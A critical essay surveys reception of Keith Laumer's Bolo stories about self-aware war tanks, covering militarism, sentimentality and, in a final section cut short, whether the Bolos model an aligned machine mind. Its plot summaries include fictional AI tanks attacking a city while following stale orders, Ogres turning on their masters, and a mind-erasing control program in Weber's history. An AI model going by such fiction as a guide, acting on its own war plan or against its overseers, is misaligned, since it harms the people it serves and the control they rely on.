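# How critics have read Keith Laumer's Bolo stories

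## The stories and the record of criticism

The Bolo stories, published between 1960 and 1986, are science fiction by the American writer Keith Laumer (1925–1993) about giant tanks that can think. The tanks, called Bolos, come in numbered models, or Marks, spread over many centuries of fictional history. The early Marks are automated weapons without minds, but the later ones are self-aware. They reason, remember, and invoke the honor of their unit, the Dinochrome Brigade. In most of the stories they serve a human government called the Concordiat, and some keep serving after the humans have lost interest in them.

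The series is military science fiction. Three judgments of it matter most here: that the stories present soldiering as a model for life, that they are sentimental, and that they are an early portrayal of a powerful artificial mind whose aims remain in line with its makers'. Rather little published criticism supports any of these judgments, and most of it is short.

According to the critic John Clute's entry *Laumer, Keith* in the SF Encyclopedia, the field's standard reference work, Laumer served in the army from 1943 to 1945 and in the Air Force from 1953 to 1956. He then joined the diplomatic corps, and returned to the Air Force as a captain in 1960. The first Bolo story came out in November of that year.

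### What Laumer published

Laumer wrote six Bolo stories in the first sixteen years, a small share of the output of a writer Clute calls "extremely prolific". G. W. Thomas's *Bolos* surveys them in order of publication and is the source for the magazine dates here. The date of the first collection comes from the *Bolo* page of the bibliographic site Author Wars.

| First appeared | Work | In one line |
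|---|---|---|
| November 1960, *Fantasy & Science Fiction* | "Combat Unit" | A damaged Bolo wakes, recovers its faculties piece by piece and waits for rescue. |
| September 1961, *If* | "Courier" (also "The Frozen Planet") | Laumer's diplomat hero Retief meets an antique Bolo and disables it. |
| October 1963, *Worlds of Tomorrow* | "The Night of the Trolls" | A man wakes from long sleep in a ruined world and pits one early Bolo against another. |
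| January 1967, *Analog* | "The Last Command" | A buried Bolo heads for a populated area, still fighting an old war, and a veteran goes to meet it. |
| October 1969, *Analog* | "A Relic of War" | A town's mascot, an old Bolo, fights once more while a government agent waits to destroy it. |
| March 1976, *Analog* | "Field Test" | Memos, letters and conversations tell of the first battle of a new thinking Bolo. |
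| August 1976, Berkley/Putnam | *Bolo: The Annals of the Dinochrome Brigade* | The six stories, with linking material and a mock history of the tanks. |
| 1986, Baen | *Rogue Bolo* | The title story, about a Bolo with its own plan of war, and "Final Mission", in which a boy wakes a Bolo in a museum shed. |
| 1990, Baen | *The Compleat Bolo* | Both books in one volume. |

The Bolo in "Courier" makes only what Thomas calls a brief cameo. Bibliographers disagree about how to classify *Rogue Bolo*. Thomas describes the title piece as a novel that Laumer expanded from "Field Test", Clute lists the book as a collection of linked stories, and JABberwocky Literary Agency's page for *The Compleat Bolo* lists two novellas. *The Stars Must Wait* (1990) expands "The Night of the Trolls" to novel length. Clute calls it weak, and Thomas calls it padded.

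Thomas points out that Laumer began at the end of the Bolos' history. "Combat Unit" already has the Brigade, the self-aware tanks and their long past, and its hero is a Mark XXXIII, the last model of the line. Most of the other stories go back to earlier models, but they rarely show them in their prime. Laumer plainly preferred the aftermath, when the tanks are buried, obsolete or kept as curiosities. Thomas guesses that this is because Laumer was young in the Second World War, when tanks broke through enemy lines, and was writing in an age when nuclear missiles made them seem minor.

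The 1976 collection turned episodes that had been scattered across four magazines over sixteen years into a chronicle. According to JABberwocky's contents list, the book opens with "The Night of the Trolls", which has primitive machines, and ends with "Combat Unit", the first story written. The stories in between run roughly in the order of the tanks' development. Critics who praise the long sweep of Bolo history are largely praising this arrangement.

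### The mock history of the tanks

For that collection Laumer wrote "A Short History of the Bolo Fighting Machines", a parody of a technical history that starts with real tanks and continues into the far future. Thomas says it was the introduction to the 1976 book. Baen reprinted it in *Rogue Bolo*. When Baen combined the two books in an omnibus, it kept only one copy and put it at the end, where Thomas thinks it is less effective.

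The publisher's site SF Gateway reproduces the passage most relevant to the tanks' minds. It begins with the Mark XV Model M, the first Bolo designed to operate normally with no one on board. This model spreads across the human worlds and stays in service on remote planets for more than two centuries. Its weapons and circuits improve, but its basic design hardly changes. Military leaders worry about the "possibility of capture and use of a Bolo by an enemy", and their worry eventually leads to the next and final great advance, the self-directing Mark XX.

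Laumer mentions in a parenthesis that the Mark XX is also, "quite incidentally", self-aware. So the machine mind at the center of the series begins as a by-product of a security measure. The High Command receives the new model coldly, and Laumer writes that it "now professed to believe" that a Bolo without an operator might run amok. The wording is sarcastic about the generals, and a reader can take it as a hint that Laumer thought the fear overblown.

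Laumer doesn't explain in this passage why self-direction should protect against capture. Presumably a captor would have to win over a tank with its own judgment, whereas anyone at the controls can use a tank without it. Laumer had already shown this weakness in two stories. The Bolo in "Courier" is a Model M, about two hundred years old, and Retief and a companion beat it by getting at its controls. In "The Night of the Trolls" a petty warlord rides in a Mark III, which has no way to refuse him. The 1976 rationale probably grew out of these stories. If so, it is an afterthought, and it isn't evidence of what Laumer had in mind in 1960, when the thinking tank of "Combat Unit" appeared without any such explanation.

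### Laumer's Bolos and other people's

The Bolos became a shared world used by several authors. Publishers Weekly's notice of *Bolo Strike*, a novel by William H. Keith, Jr., credits Laumer as the first to write about the tanks and says that others carried on the concept after his death. The simplest way to separate Laumer's stories from the rest is to use *The Compleat Bolo*, which contains only his work. Together with *The Stars Must Wait*, it covers all of Laumer's Bolo books.

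The line between Laumer's work and later additions is easy to lose because David Weber, one of the later authors, wrote a second mock history, *A Brief Technical History of the Bolo*, which Baen Books advertises as a bonus in his collection *Bolo!*. Its fictional author, Professor Felix Hermes, holds the Laumer Chair of Military History and publishes in the year 4029. Hermes complains of "much confusion" in the surviving records and sets out to correct the model numbers. The piece is a graceful joke about a series that had grown untidy, and it gave readers a far more orderly system than Laumer ever had.

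Encyclopedia-style summaries of the "Bolo universe" tend to merge the two histories. A reader may learn from them that Bolos carry a program that erases the tank's mind if it refuses an authorized order. That program belongs to Weber's history, where it destroys a Bolo named Nike in the 1995 story "Miles to Go", so it is not evidence of what Laumer thought about controlling machines.

Baen's advertising shows the character of the tanks shifting. For Weber's book, Baen describes minds designed for selfless service and compares each Bolo to a knight without fear or reproach, whereas in Laumer's mock history the mind is incidental. On its page for Laumer's omnibus, *The Compleat Bolo*, Baen emphasizes doubt, asking whether you can trust your armed servants not to turn on you and whether the Bolo is humanity's worst enemy or its only hope. Neither blurb is criticism, but someone who comes to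 Laumer from the later novels will probably expect more chivalry and less unease than the earlier books contain.

### The reviews of 1976 to 1982

Both of the early notices whose judgments can be reported come from gaming magazines. C. Ben Ostrander gave the paperback of *Bolo* three sentences in *Space Gamer* for July–August 1977, under the heading "Paperbacks of note". Ostrander calls the tanks "those crazy cybertanks" and recommends the book because a Bolo is "somewhat similar" to the Ogre, the giant robot tank of a board game that another contributor reviews in the same issue. The game was new, but Laumer had been using the idea since 1960. Ostrander promises "a rewarding experience" but does not discuss plot, prose or theme. Frederik Pohl's novel *Gateway* gets a full discussion of its characters and unanswered questions in the same column.

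Chris Henderson covered the collection in *Dragon*, the *Dungeons & Dragons* magazine, in October 1982. EN World's summary of that issue quotes him calling the Bolo "the most inventive science-fiction land weapon ever put before the reading public". The praise should be read in the context of the column, where Henderson uses superlatives freely and calls another book "the most interesting new collection on the market".

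Indexes list four more reviews but do not record what the reviewers argued. Author Wars lists Robert Chilson's review in *Delap's F & SF Review* (January 1977), and FantLab lists the May 1977 *Galaxy* column in which Spider Robinson discussed the book. Cross (2011), an index to the British magazine *Vector*, lists John Collick's review of December 1979. Author Wars' page for *Rogue Bolo* lists Jackson Houser's review in *Fantasy Review* (April 1986).

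Ostrander and Henderson wrote for wargamers who liked armored units, and both praised the Bolo as a unit. A complaint about militarism or sentiment, if anyone made one at the time, would more likely have appeared in *Delap's*, *Galaxy* or *Vector*, which addressed readers of fiction. Ostrander's and Henderson's praise therefore does not show that reviewers of the period in general saw only hardware.

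### The Encyclopedia's verdict

Clute gives the Bolos one long sentence in a long entry, but it has more critical content than both gaming notices together. Clute classes the books as military science fiction and describes them as the history of a unit of constantly upgraded sentient tanks. Clute writes that the tanks' loyalty "to a long-vanished imperium" is so extended "that a sense of Time Abyss can occasionally be felt". Time Abyss is the Encyclopedia's term for the awe of looking into immense stretches of time.

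The image of a vanished empire fits only some of the stories. In "Courier" people speak of "Concordiat times" as long past, but in "A Relic of War" the Concordiat still exists and sends an agent, and in "Field Test" the tank is new and its government is fighting to survive. Most of the stories do share a narrower theme that both Clute and Thomas noticed, a loyalty that has outlasted its usefulness to the people who receive it. Clute's word "occasionally" fairly describes how often that loyalty inspires awe.

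Clute ranks the Bolos low. Clute finds the Imperium novels, about a government that polices parallel worlds, the most interesting of Laumer's series. Clute credits Laumer with three major series and two minor ones, and since the Imperium, the comic Lafayette O'Leary books and the Retief stories seem to be the major three, the Bolos must be one of the minor two. Clute predicts that "Laumer will be best remembered" for the novels about supermen, rather than for any of the series. Their typical hero is a loner, often an orphan, who finds that the world is a trap and that his frustrated competence hides something close to godhood.

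Clute thinks the best of Laumer's standalone novels is *A Plague of Demons* (1965), which is also about thinking tanks. In it, aliens steal human fighting men and build them into war machines as command centers. The hero, now a tank, regains his autonomy and leads a revolt. Thomas counts the novel as part of the core of the Bolo canon, while noting that alien tanks aren't technically Bolos. Comparing it with the Bolo stories suggests a reason for Clute's ranking, though Clute doesn't give it. A reader who values Laumer for the daydream of a captive who discovers his power and breaks free will see a Bolo, which has the power and keeps serving, as a lesser version of the idea.

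Publishers have not entirely followed Clute's forecast. Gollancz's *Three By Laumer* (2017) collects the first Imperium novel, the first Retief collection and *Bolo*, but none of the superman novels. Scholars have added little on either side, and Clute's entry lists only one work about Laumer, a 1990 bibliography. The longer readings of the Bolo stories are recent, online and written by people who enjoy them. Thomas thinks no one does this kind of story better. Alan Brown's *Who Guards the Guards?* (2016), a review of the omnibus, starts from the real prospect of weapons that choose their own targets.

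## Do the stories glorify war?

The Bolo stories are about soldiers and weapons, but so are many anti-war novels. *Military SF*, an entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, traces a militaristic tradition back to the 1950s and 1960s. It names Robert Heinlein's *Starship Troopers* (1959) and Gordon Dickson's Dorsai novels as early examples, and says Jerry Pournelle continued the tradition "most aggressively" in the 1970s. It doesn't list the Bolos with these works, but mentions them later, in a paragraph about older material that military science fiction absorbed. That paragraph also mentions Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, a race of machines hostile to all life, and adds that many other stories have thinking hardware on humanity's side, "most famously" Laumer's.

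A second entry, *Weapons* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, is less favorable. It counts the Bolos, along with the powered armor in *Starship Troopers*, among power fantasies of "intimate weaponry", and it connects heroes' closeness to their weapons with a "simplistic" kind of daydream. Yet it calls the Dinochrome Brigade series "interesting". It also calls the tanks "modest inventions" compared with fiction that merges human bodies with machines, such as Laumer's own *A Plague of Demons*. Neither entry calls Laumer a militarist.

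The writers Laumer was published alongside don't settle whether his stories glorify war. In 1975 Dickson edited the anthology *Combat SF*. According to the table of contents reprinted in Black Gate's *Vintage Treasures*, it included Laumer's "The Last Command" along with a Berserker story and one of David Drake's tales of a mercenary tank regiment, Hammer's Slammers. It also had stories by Joe Haldeman and Harry Harrison, who both wrote well-known novels against Heinlein's view of war.

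### The case for the charge

No critic seems to have argued at length that the Bolo stories are militaristic, so anyone making that case has to piece it together. They would need to show that Laumer held up soldiers and force as models for life or politics, not just that he wrote about war.

In *There Will Be War!*, Chris Hables Gray (1994) argues that most pro-war science fiction since Vietnam rests on the belief that war is natural and inevitable, a necessary part of human nature or of manhood, and that humans will have to fight nasty aliens someday anyway. This more basic belief has replaced a promise earlier writers often made, that some superweapon would bring universal peace.

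A critic who thinks Laumer glorifies war would probably say that his stories rank military virtues highest, portray civilians and officials as venal or foolish, always make the enemy the aggressor, and settle everything by force. The stories support some of this. Brown points out that the tanks have nothing like Isaac Asimov's laws against harming humans, and that their makers program them with honor, camaraderie, bravery and dedication instead. "Final Mission" has corrupt town officials. But the argument is harder to make about the two stories that should support it best, Laumer's first Bolo story and the one with the most fighting between Bolos.

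### "Combat Unit"

The tank narrates Laumer's "Combat Unit". It calls itself a Mark XXXI, not the Mark XXXIII of Thomas's summary, so it isn't quite the last of the line. It wakes in an armored room with most of its memory cut off. Mechanical arms unfold around it, and it assumes they are weapons. While fighting them, it finds that its guns are gone, its hull is rusting, and someone has welded crude tools onto it. It taps a microphone and hears two of the Enemy quarreling. The Enemy had stripped the captured tanks and used them as wrecking machines, and one of the two has now tried to gain a military advantage from this one. When they try to electrocute it, it stores the current, blows up their power plant and wakes its surviving comrades, who are rusting on a ramp nearby.

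Soldierly virtue ranks highest in this story. The tank's basic personality data start with simple sensations, followed immediately by its Commander's voice, loyalty, obedience and comradeship. Its proudest memory is of an attack in which it blew off its own fused treads, ground forward on bare wheels and parked on top of an enemy missile tube. The brigade's anthem reminds it of "the loneliness of victory, the emptiness of challenge without an able foe". That is the most militaristic phrase in the story, because a soldier who finds life empty without an enemy has a reason to want one.

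The rest of the charge fits badly. There are no foolish civilians, because no civilian speaks. The bunglers are an alien general who refuses to accept responsibility and a subordinate whom the general threatens with execution. Laumer doesn't reveal who started the war, either. The armored room is a decontamination chamber, so at least some of the arms were probably cleaning equipment. The tank did the first damage. The Enemy aren't innocent, since they wanted a weapon, but one of them calls the tank an "Alien engine of destruction", which is a fair description from their point of view.

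After the tank forces its way out of the room, the story becomes harder to judge. The tanks march on an Enemy population center about 23 kilometers away, where they can use a power station to send a distress signal. They surround its dome and break it open. Laumer gives this one sentence and never mentions the inhabitants again. The omission could be indifference on his part, or a cold joke about what a perfect soldier leaves out of a report.

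The events that follow give the joke some support. A human voice answers the signal and explains that the tank has been out of action for three hundred years. The war has been a stalemate for more than two centuries, and both sides have sunk to "a preatomic technological level in almost every respect". The new commander thinks the brigade could still turn the tide, and orders it to hold its position against all assault and all negotiation. Relief will take 47 years to arrive. The tank puts on Bizet's *L'Arlésienne*, plans to look into the nature of time and death, and waits, "at peace".

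Three centuries of fighting have ruined everyone without deciding anything, yet no one in the story doubts that the war should go on. That comes close to the permanent war Gray describes. Readers can find irony in this, but Laumer doesn't insist on it.

### "The Night of the Trolls"

Three years later the villain was a warlord. Laumer (1963), in "The Night of the Trolls", has a starship crewman named Jackson wake from a test of a hibernation tank to find that nearly eighty years have passed and a war has emptied the country. His old shipmate Mallon woke twenty years before him and has made himself a baron, with slaves, four thousand troops and a palace in a former Hilton hotel. Mallon wants to conquer the world, or at least the Atlantic seaboard. For that he needs the arms at the old base, which a Bolo guards. A second, stronger Bolo stands at his own gate, but he can't get near it, because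 a shipmate whom he later killed set it to fire on anyone except the rest of the crew. (Thomas calls the pair a Mark I and a Mark III. In the magazine text they are a Mark II and a Mark III.)

Laumer makes fun of Mallon's army. The sentries at the private apartments have orders to shoot, but their obedience to rank makes them useless. Jackson gets past them by putting on an officer's uniform, shouting at them, and inventing a rule about "Special Cosmic Top Secret Couriers."

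The Encyclopedia's idea of intimate weaponry fits Mallon very well. Once Jackson has unlocked the stronger tank for him, Mallon boasts that he will trample the other one "under my treads". Jackson points out that the Bolo has treads, while Mallon has only "a couple of fallen arches". Mallon replies that it's the same thing: "I am the Great Troll." The story does contain a power fantasy, but Laumer gives it to the villain and makes fun of it.

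The story presents military duty more favorably than military rank. The sentry Bolo at the base still has ammunition for its light weapons, but for twenty years it has kept Mallon's scavengers away by aiming its empty heavy guns. Jackson finds the body of another shipmate inside the Bolo. The man had apparently twisted his own broken leg to stay awake at the controls. Jackson takes over from the dead man, backs away across the field and lures Mallon's tank into an open missile silo.

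Jackson wins that fight by force. Mallon wanted to strip the starship and enslave its sleeping crew, but Jackson launches it and means to rebuild "a world for them to come back to". However, he watches the launch from the palace balcony, having driven there in the surviving Bolo, and Laumer never addresses how he will govern or who could stop him. A skeptic could fairly say that the story presents the tank as a problem only when the wrong man has it.

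### Warnings and relics

Brown, a retired reserve officer, reads the stories as a warning about giving machines power over life and death. He adds that Laumer makes clear how badly humans handle that power. "The Night of the Trolls" supports both points. The sentry nearly kills Jackson, who belongs to the base it guards, and Mallon shows what a man may do with a tank that can't refuse his orders.

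This answers the complaint about force quite well, but it hardly addresses the complaint about virtue. Brown writes that in the best possible world, loyalty and honor are themselves a check on military power, and clearly thinks that a Bolo's loyalty is what makes it bearable. A critic who believes that Laumer overrates soldierly virtue could accept the whole warning and still hold that objection. Critics on either side could cite Brown's description of "Field Test" as "a triumph of military virtues over common sense".

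Thomas, perhaps unintentionally, offers a different defense by noting that nearly all the tanks are relics. A writer who wanted to glorify war would presumably have started with the great campaigns. Even in "Combat Unit," where the war is still going on, the tank is three centuries out of date.

The relics in the stories are evidence against the idea that Laumer relished battle for its own sake, but they are consistent with the idea that he thought soldiers were the best people, and may even support it. People also put old tanks in town squares out of pride. Thomas calls Laumer's approach nostalgic and admires him for "a message about bravery and loyalty and honor". Setting a story long after the war also lets Laumer avoid explaining what the war was about, which makes courage easier to admire.

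In *Starship Troopers*, military service is a qualification for full citizenship and the vote. Neither "Combat Unit," which came out a year after that novel was serialized in the same magazine, nor "The Night of the Trolls" proposes anything similar. If the charge of militarism is fair, it applies to Laumer's idea of good character rather than to his politics.

### Tanks with people in them

Thomas calls Drake's Slammers series "an obvious disciple of the Bolos". That may be right, though Drake drew more directly on his service with an armored cavalry regiment in Vietnam and Cambodia. His supertanks have human crews, who fight for pay.

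In *The Horrors of War*, Brown (2022) reports that some people accused Drake of glorifying war, but says the first book in the series, *Hammer's Slammers* (1979), reads more like horror. In "The Butcher's Bill" the regiment destroys irreplaceable alien buildings because the enemy is using the ground around them as a base. In "Under the Hammer" a recruit with almost no training lands in the middle of an artillery barrage. "Cultural Conflict" starts when one jumpy trooper shoots a native creature, and it ends in genocide.

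The contributors to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction don't quite agree about David Drake. *Military SF* describes him as a writer of "heroic exploits" in a period when militaristic fiction had become "extraordinarily strident". In *Drake, David A*, Clute stresses Drake's attention to soldiers on the ground and thinks the officers in Drake's fiction generally deserve the suspicion they face.

Drake was the one accused of glorifying war, but Laumer's depiction of it is much cleaner. When a Bolo blows off its own treads, it shows the courage of a wounded soldier without any blood, and the depot restores the tank to its "original glittering beauty" after each campaign. Drake's guns tear people apart, and he makes a massacre the subject of a story, while Laumer spends only half a line on his tanks breaking open an inhabited dome. To the people inside, a Bolo would have looked much like a Berserker.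 Making a tank the hero lets Laumer leave out most of what war does to bodies, which is a better argument against him than anything about venal officials.

### *Ogre* and the later books

Game designers saw early on that they could use the Bolo's weaponry without its virtue. In *Ogre* (1977), the board game that Ostrander mentioned, one player has a single robot tank and the other has a small army that must stop it. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Ogre* says the Bolos influenced the concept, and the designer, Steve Jackson, confirms this. In *Notes on the Ogre*, he credits the Bolo tales and Colin Kapp's story "Gottlos" with feeding a fascination with tanks. He also complains that Bolos are "just too darn big". They would be easy to hit and would never pay for themselves, so he kept his own machines to 50 meters or less.

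*Ogre* was nearly a licensed Bolo game. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Ogre*, Steve Jackson Games originally planned to seek a license, but it cost too much for a game selling at $2.95. The company says the main change was made because Laumer's tanks were self-aware. The first *Ogre* background made the Ogres mere machines, in contrast to a "monster tank with a heart of gold", but in his early notes Jackson thought of them as personalities. In the fiction later written around the game, the Ogres eventually turn on their masters.

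Players liked the Ogres even though these huge tanks have no honor. "Personally, I like being the Ogre," Jackson wrote. So some of the excitement of the Bolo stories probably comes from the hardware too, and Laumer's warnings don't remove it.

Other writers kept the theme of honor in their Bolo stories. By 2016 Brown counted six shared-world anthologies and seven separate novels. Publishers Weekly, the book trade's main review magazine, reviewed two of the novels very differently. The reviewer of *Bolo Strike* thought it had the complexity of a good computer war game, "and about as much depth", and that to enjoy it you have to turn off the part of your mind that is interested in people. The reviewer of *The Road to Damascus*, by John Ringo and Linda Evans, recommended it to readers "interested in ethics as well as tactics" and called it a "strong cautionary tale", though not always a subtle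 one. In the novel, a Bolo saves the planet Jefferson from invaders. Radical utopians then take over the government and try to use the tank to exterminate their class enemies, and the tank starts to question why it exists.

Neither review is evidence about Laumer, but the second shows how other writers could change his warning. His tyrant was a soldier with a private army, while Ringo and Evans's are civilian ideologues who rise to power after a period of unpopular taxes and conscription. By the reviewer's account, the more thoughtful of these two novels emphasizes the untrustworthiness of civilian government more than Laumer did in 1963.

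## Are the stories sentimental?

Laumer's admirers mostly concede that the stories are sentimental. Brown writes that Laumer "wore his sentimentality on his sleeve", and Eugene R., a reader commenting on Brown's review, calls the sentimentality "impossible to deny" but "also hard to resist". They seem to mean that the stories are openly emotional, and they like them for it. Critics usually use the word to fault a writer for asking for more feeling than the work justifies. Readers' tears can't show whether Laumer does this, because a good story can produce them too. It makes more sense to look at how he produces them and what he leaves out to do so.

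### "The Last Command"

Brown thinks "The Last Command" is perhaps the best of all the Bolo stories. More than seventy years after a war, construction work for a new spaceport accidentally wakes a Bolo Mark XXVIII that the army had buried deep underground. The tank is damaged, disoriented and highly radioactive. It assumes that the war is still on, mistakes a nearby city for an enemy fortress and sets off to attack it, and the engineers can't stop it. An old lieutenant named Sanders recognizes the tank on a news screen as his former command unit and goes out to meet it, and the city survives. Sanders knows that the radiation will kill him, but Thomas says in the summary in *Bolos* that he doesn't care, because he gets to ride a Bolo one last time.

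Laumer alternates between the tank's first-person narration and third-person scenes of the people above ground. Readers therefore know that the tank believes it is carrying out its last orders, while almost everyone in the story sees only a machine on a rampage.

Without that voice, little pathos is left. Two reviews leave the old man out of their summaries, and both summaries could describe a monster movie. In Kirkus Reviews' *Combat SF*, a 1975 notice of the anthology Dickson edited, the tank "plows to earth's surface to destroy mankind". The reviewer thought the anthology's stories "just fair". Steve (2021), summing up the January 1967 *Analog* in *Diary Review*, still gave the story four stars, the joint highest mark in the issue.

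The tanks narrate in a cool voice. In a passage of "Combat Unit" on the Baen Books site, the tank calculates that 98.92 percent of its memory is intact. When a mechanical arm swings toward it, it notes, "I have several seconds before it will be in offensive position". Then it finds an open breaker on its main combat circuit and closes it "with frantic haste", one of the few signs that it feels anything. The tank in "The Last Command" narrates in the same way. It reports its condition as data and doesn't plead, so readers have to supply the feeling that a sentimental writer would usually supply for them.

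Sanders gets the warmer language. LibraryThing reproduces the speech in which he explains what the tank is. He says he took the Brigade in, ran the Enemy down in a 33-hour fight and lost sixteen units, and that the Brigade won honors for it. Then "the triple-dyed yellow-bottoms at Headquarters" decided that the tanks were too radioactive to clean at a reasonable cost. After a final review, they buried the tanks two hundred meters down and poured in special concrete. Sanders gulps and blinks when he mentions the review. He calls the tank Lenny, from its unit letters LNE, and his eyes light up at the thought that a few million tons of rock couldn't hold it.

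Laumer does push readers' emotions here. He uses a gulp, a blink and a pet name to show them how to feel about a tank, and an insult to show them whom to blame. Honors and a final review are for people, so when Sanders uses these regimental terms, he makes the disposal of contaminated equipment seem like a betrayal of comrades.

But the speech also includes Headquarters' side. The tanks really were too radioactive to handle, and the radiation that led Headquarters to bury Lenny kills Sanders. Headquarters' real failure was leaving the tank able to wake up. A LibraryThing reviewer dryly calls Lenny "inexpertly de-commissioned".

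Thomas reads the abandoned tanks as an analogy for society's lack of interest in its veterans. The reading is natural, since Sanders is a neglected veteran and Laumer brings him together with one of the tanks. Thomas doesn't mention that the analogy also has a harsher side, since the tank comes up out of the ground and marches on the city that forgot it.

### What readers have made of it

The story did well from the start. Author Wars' *The Last Command* shows that Harry Harrison and Brian Aldiss reprinted it in *Best SF: 1967*. Silver reports in *My Favorite Science Fiction Story* that Anne McCaffrey chose it for a 1999 anthology in which seventeen writers each picked a favorite story, but points out that a favorite isn't necessarily the best. McCaffrey had written a well-known series about a starship with a woman's brain, so the idea of a devoted machine was familiar to her.

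Another review of that anthology, reposted as Amazing Stories' *Repatriated SF Site Review* (2026), lists "The Last Command" among the stories that make the book worth its price. The reviewer calls the contributions by Theodore Sturgeon and Roger Zelazny moving, but doesn't use the word for Laumer's.

Brown first read the story as a teenager and finds it even more moving now, as a retired officer. This may be a sign that the story is good, since a story that deepens as readers come to know its subject usually is. But Brown may also be moved because the story flatters retired officers, since only an old retired officer can save the city.

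In *The Last Command by Keith Laumer* (2022), the Short SF Reviews reviewer instead takes the story as a warning about leaving intelligent weapons lying around after a war. The reviewer had read it in the anthology *The World Turned Upside Down*, whose editors, including David Drake, wrote about veterans and the sense of duty and even saw the machines as somewhat sympathetic. The reviewer adds that neither reading rules out the other. That is a point in Laumer's favor, because a thoroughly sentimental story would have lost the warning.

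### The objection and the best reply

A critic could argue that the stories are sentimental because Laumer makes the Bolo impossible to dislike and surrounds it with worse characters. The machine is brave and loyal, and it bears no grudge against the people who have treated it badly. Pentapod, in *Review of 'Bolo' on 'Goodreads'*, finds the Bolo characters "much more engaging than the human ones", who are mostly superficial and full of macho bluster, but still calls some of the stories "very touching". A LibraryThing reviewer complains of two-dimensional characters. Another commenter on Brown's review, vinsentient, remembers getting "weepy" as a younger reader when the machines showed more courage and sense of duty than the "oftentimes unworthy humans they protected".

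Part of the tank's charm comes from the contrast, and Laumer controls both sides of it. The stories also lose little when the tanks die, because in "A Relic of War" and "Field Test" he kills them after they have won their battles and have nothing left to do in the plot. Even the loss of Sanders is easy to accept, because he is old and unhappy and wants to go.

David Weber has written the warmest defense of Laumer's heroes. In his September 2001 *Preface* to a Baen Books volume of Laumer reprints, he argues that the tales are less about triumph than about an individual's "ironclad responsibility to try". He writes that Laumer's characters live up to heroic virtues with "absolutely no sense that doing so made them special", which fits the tanks' matter-of-fact narration. Weber, a Bolo author himself, was hardly neutral, but his phrase for the tanks, "unbreakable gallantry", is a bigger problem.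 If a Bolo's makers built it with courage that can't fail, it is hard to say what the Bolo sacrifices by being brave.

The plot of "The Last Command" is a better reply. The tank's loyalty puts the city in danger. Readers who warm to its voice are warming to a machine that is on its way to kill everyone there, and Laumer keeps returning to the humans so that readers can't forget it. Sanders, who could have stayed at home, solves the problem; the tank's courage doesn't. Laumer therefore gives the real choice and the sacrifice to the man rather than the machine. Eugene R. seems to have sensed something like this, and finds caution and humor underneath the sentiment. Sanders's speech is still sentimental, but most of the story around it isn't.

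### "Final Mission"

It is harder to say the same for "Final Mission" (1986). A small boy called Dub and his older friend Mick sneak into a shed that serves as a backwater planet's war museum and accidentally activate a Bolo, unit JNA, or Johnny. The Deng, spider-like aliens, are invading again in breach of the treaty that ended the last war. The town has corrupt officials, an inept militia and an old derelict who turns out to be General Henry, a forgotten hero. He fell from power because he refused to burn out the reactors in the Bolo regiments after a war. Dub becomes Johnny's commander, and Johnny saves everyone. Afterward the tank receives honors, spends time with Dub and works on its translation of *Gilgamesh*.

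Most of what restrained the sentiment in "The Last Command" is missing here. In Brown's and Thomas's accounts, the tank threatens nobody except the invaders. Sanders was angry with Headquarters, which had a reasonable case. Henry lost his career for being kind to tanks, so his disgrace only shows that he is a good man. The introduction to one of the Baen Books Bolo anthologies says that Bolos "seldom triumph without paying a heavy price", but Johnny loses very little.

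Thomas admits that the story "offers nothing new" but defends it enthusiastically. Thomas writes that we gasp when the old bum turns out to be a master strategist, cry when the boy loses his friend, and cheer when the tank defeats the spiders. This affectionate description also makes the story sound like a series of emotional cues. Thomas reports that Johnny ends up with time to spend with Dub, so the loss we cry over doesn't seem to last.

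The story's best defense may be the tank's interest in *Gilgamesh*, the Mesopotamian epic about a king who loses his closest friend and then fails to escape death himself. It is an odd hobby for a tank that will probably outlive the boy who loves it. Laumer may have meant it to darken the happy ending, though if so, he did it very lightly.

### After the stroke

Laumer's health would be a convenient explanation for the faults of "Final Mission". He had a stroke in 1971, which Fancyclopedia's *Keith Laumer* calls devastating. It says that he recovered enough to write again, "but not to his earlier standard". LibraryThing's short biography gives the same account. In the SF Encyclopedia, Clute dates the change slightly later and says that Laumer published more sparingly after 1973. The dates probably differ because Laumer had already finished some books before the stroke. Clute's checklist includes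 new novels every year up to *The Glory Game* (1973), but none after that until *The Ultimax Man* (1978).

That novel did not mark a recovery. The Kirkus Reviews critic (1978) complained of "a fog of adolescent facetiousness" and cited *Bolo* to show that Laumer could develop an idea with some ingenuity. Clute also thinks the novel is weak, and says Laumer damaged his later work by repeating earlier inspirations "in slackened form". Laumer kept writing comic stories about Retief, but a contributor to File 770 (2010) suggests that these did little to make critics notice his best work.

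Clute's phrase describes "Final Mission" quite well, although he doesn't apply it to that story. Brown says the story repeats themes from the earlier ones, and General Henry is much like Sanders at a higher rank. Thomas disagrees, and thinks the story shows Laumer "in all his glory". Laumer's stroke can't explain the sentiment, because "The Last Command" was already sentimental and came out four years before it. "Final Mission" has just as much feeling, but much less danger to offset it.

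Laumer also changed his form, telling "Field Test" and the title piece of *Rogue Bolo* through documents instead of continuous scenes. Brown notes that Laumer wrote *Rogue Bolo* after an illness that profoundly affected his writing. Brown finds the tale coherent, but says that at times "it feels more like a detailed outline than a finished work".

Thomas offers two explanations for the style and doesn't choose between them. Laumer may have been responding to the New Wave, the 1960s movement for literary experiment in science fiction, whose adherents thought adventure stories were out of date. In that case he was using a technique from John Brunner's *The Sheep Look Up* (1972), which Brunner had borrowed from the novelist John Dos Passos. Or he may have written this way simply because he had suffered a stroke. Thomas likes the way the style shows many sides of an invasion, but thinks it lacks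 the "full emotional punch" of the earlier stories and soon becomes tiresome at novel length.

The dates fit both explanations, and both could be true. If the stroke had made long scenes difficult, Laumer had a good reason to take up a respectable method that used short ones. But the method doesn't rule out strong feeling. Eugene R. says that "Field Test", like "The Last Command", still has an emotional tug after repeated readings. Brown says that Laumer makes readers care about the tank in "Field Test", although a LibraryThing reviewer finds the story "relatively feeble". Brown calls *Rogue Bolo* a satirical farce, and Laumer doesn't seem to have been trying to make readers cry in it.

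## Are the Bolos a picture of an aligned mind?

An artificial mind is aligned, in the current sense, if its own aims match what its makers or humanity want. Obedience isn't enough, since a machine that merely follows orders will follow bad ones too. The Bolos look like good candidates, but critics have hardly discussed them this way. Clute's entry in the SF Encyclopedia mentions their loyalty but not how anyone made them loyal.

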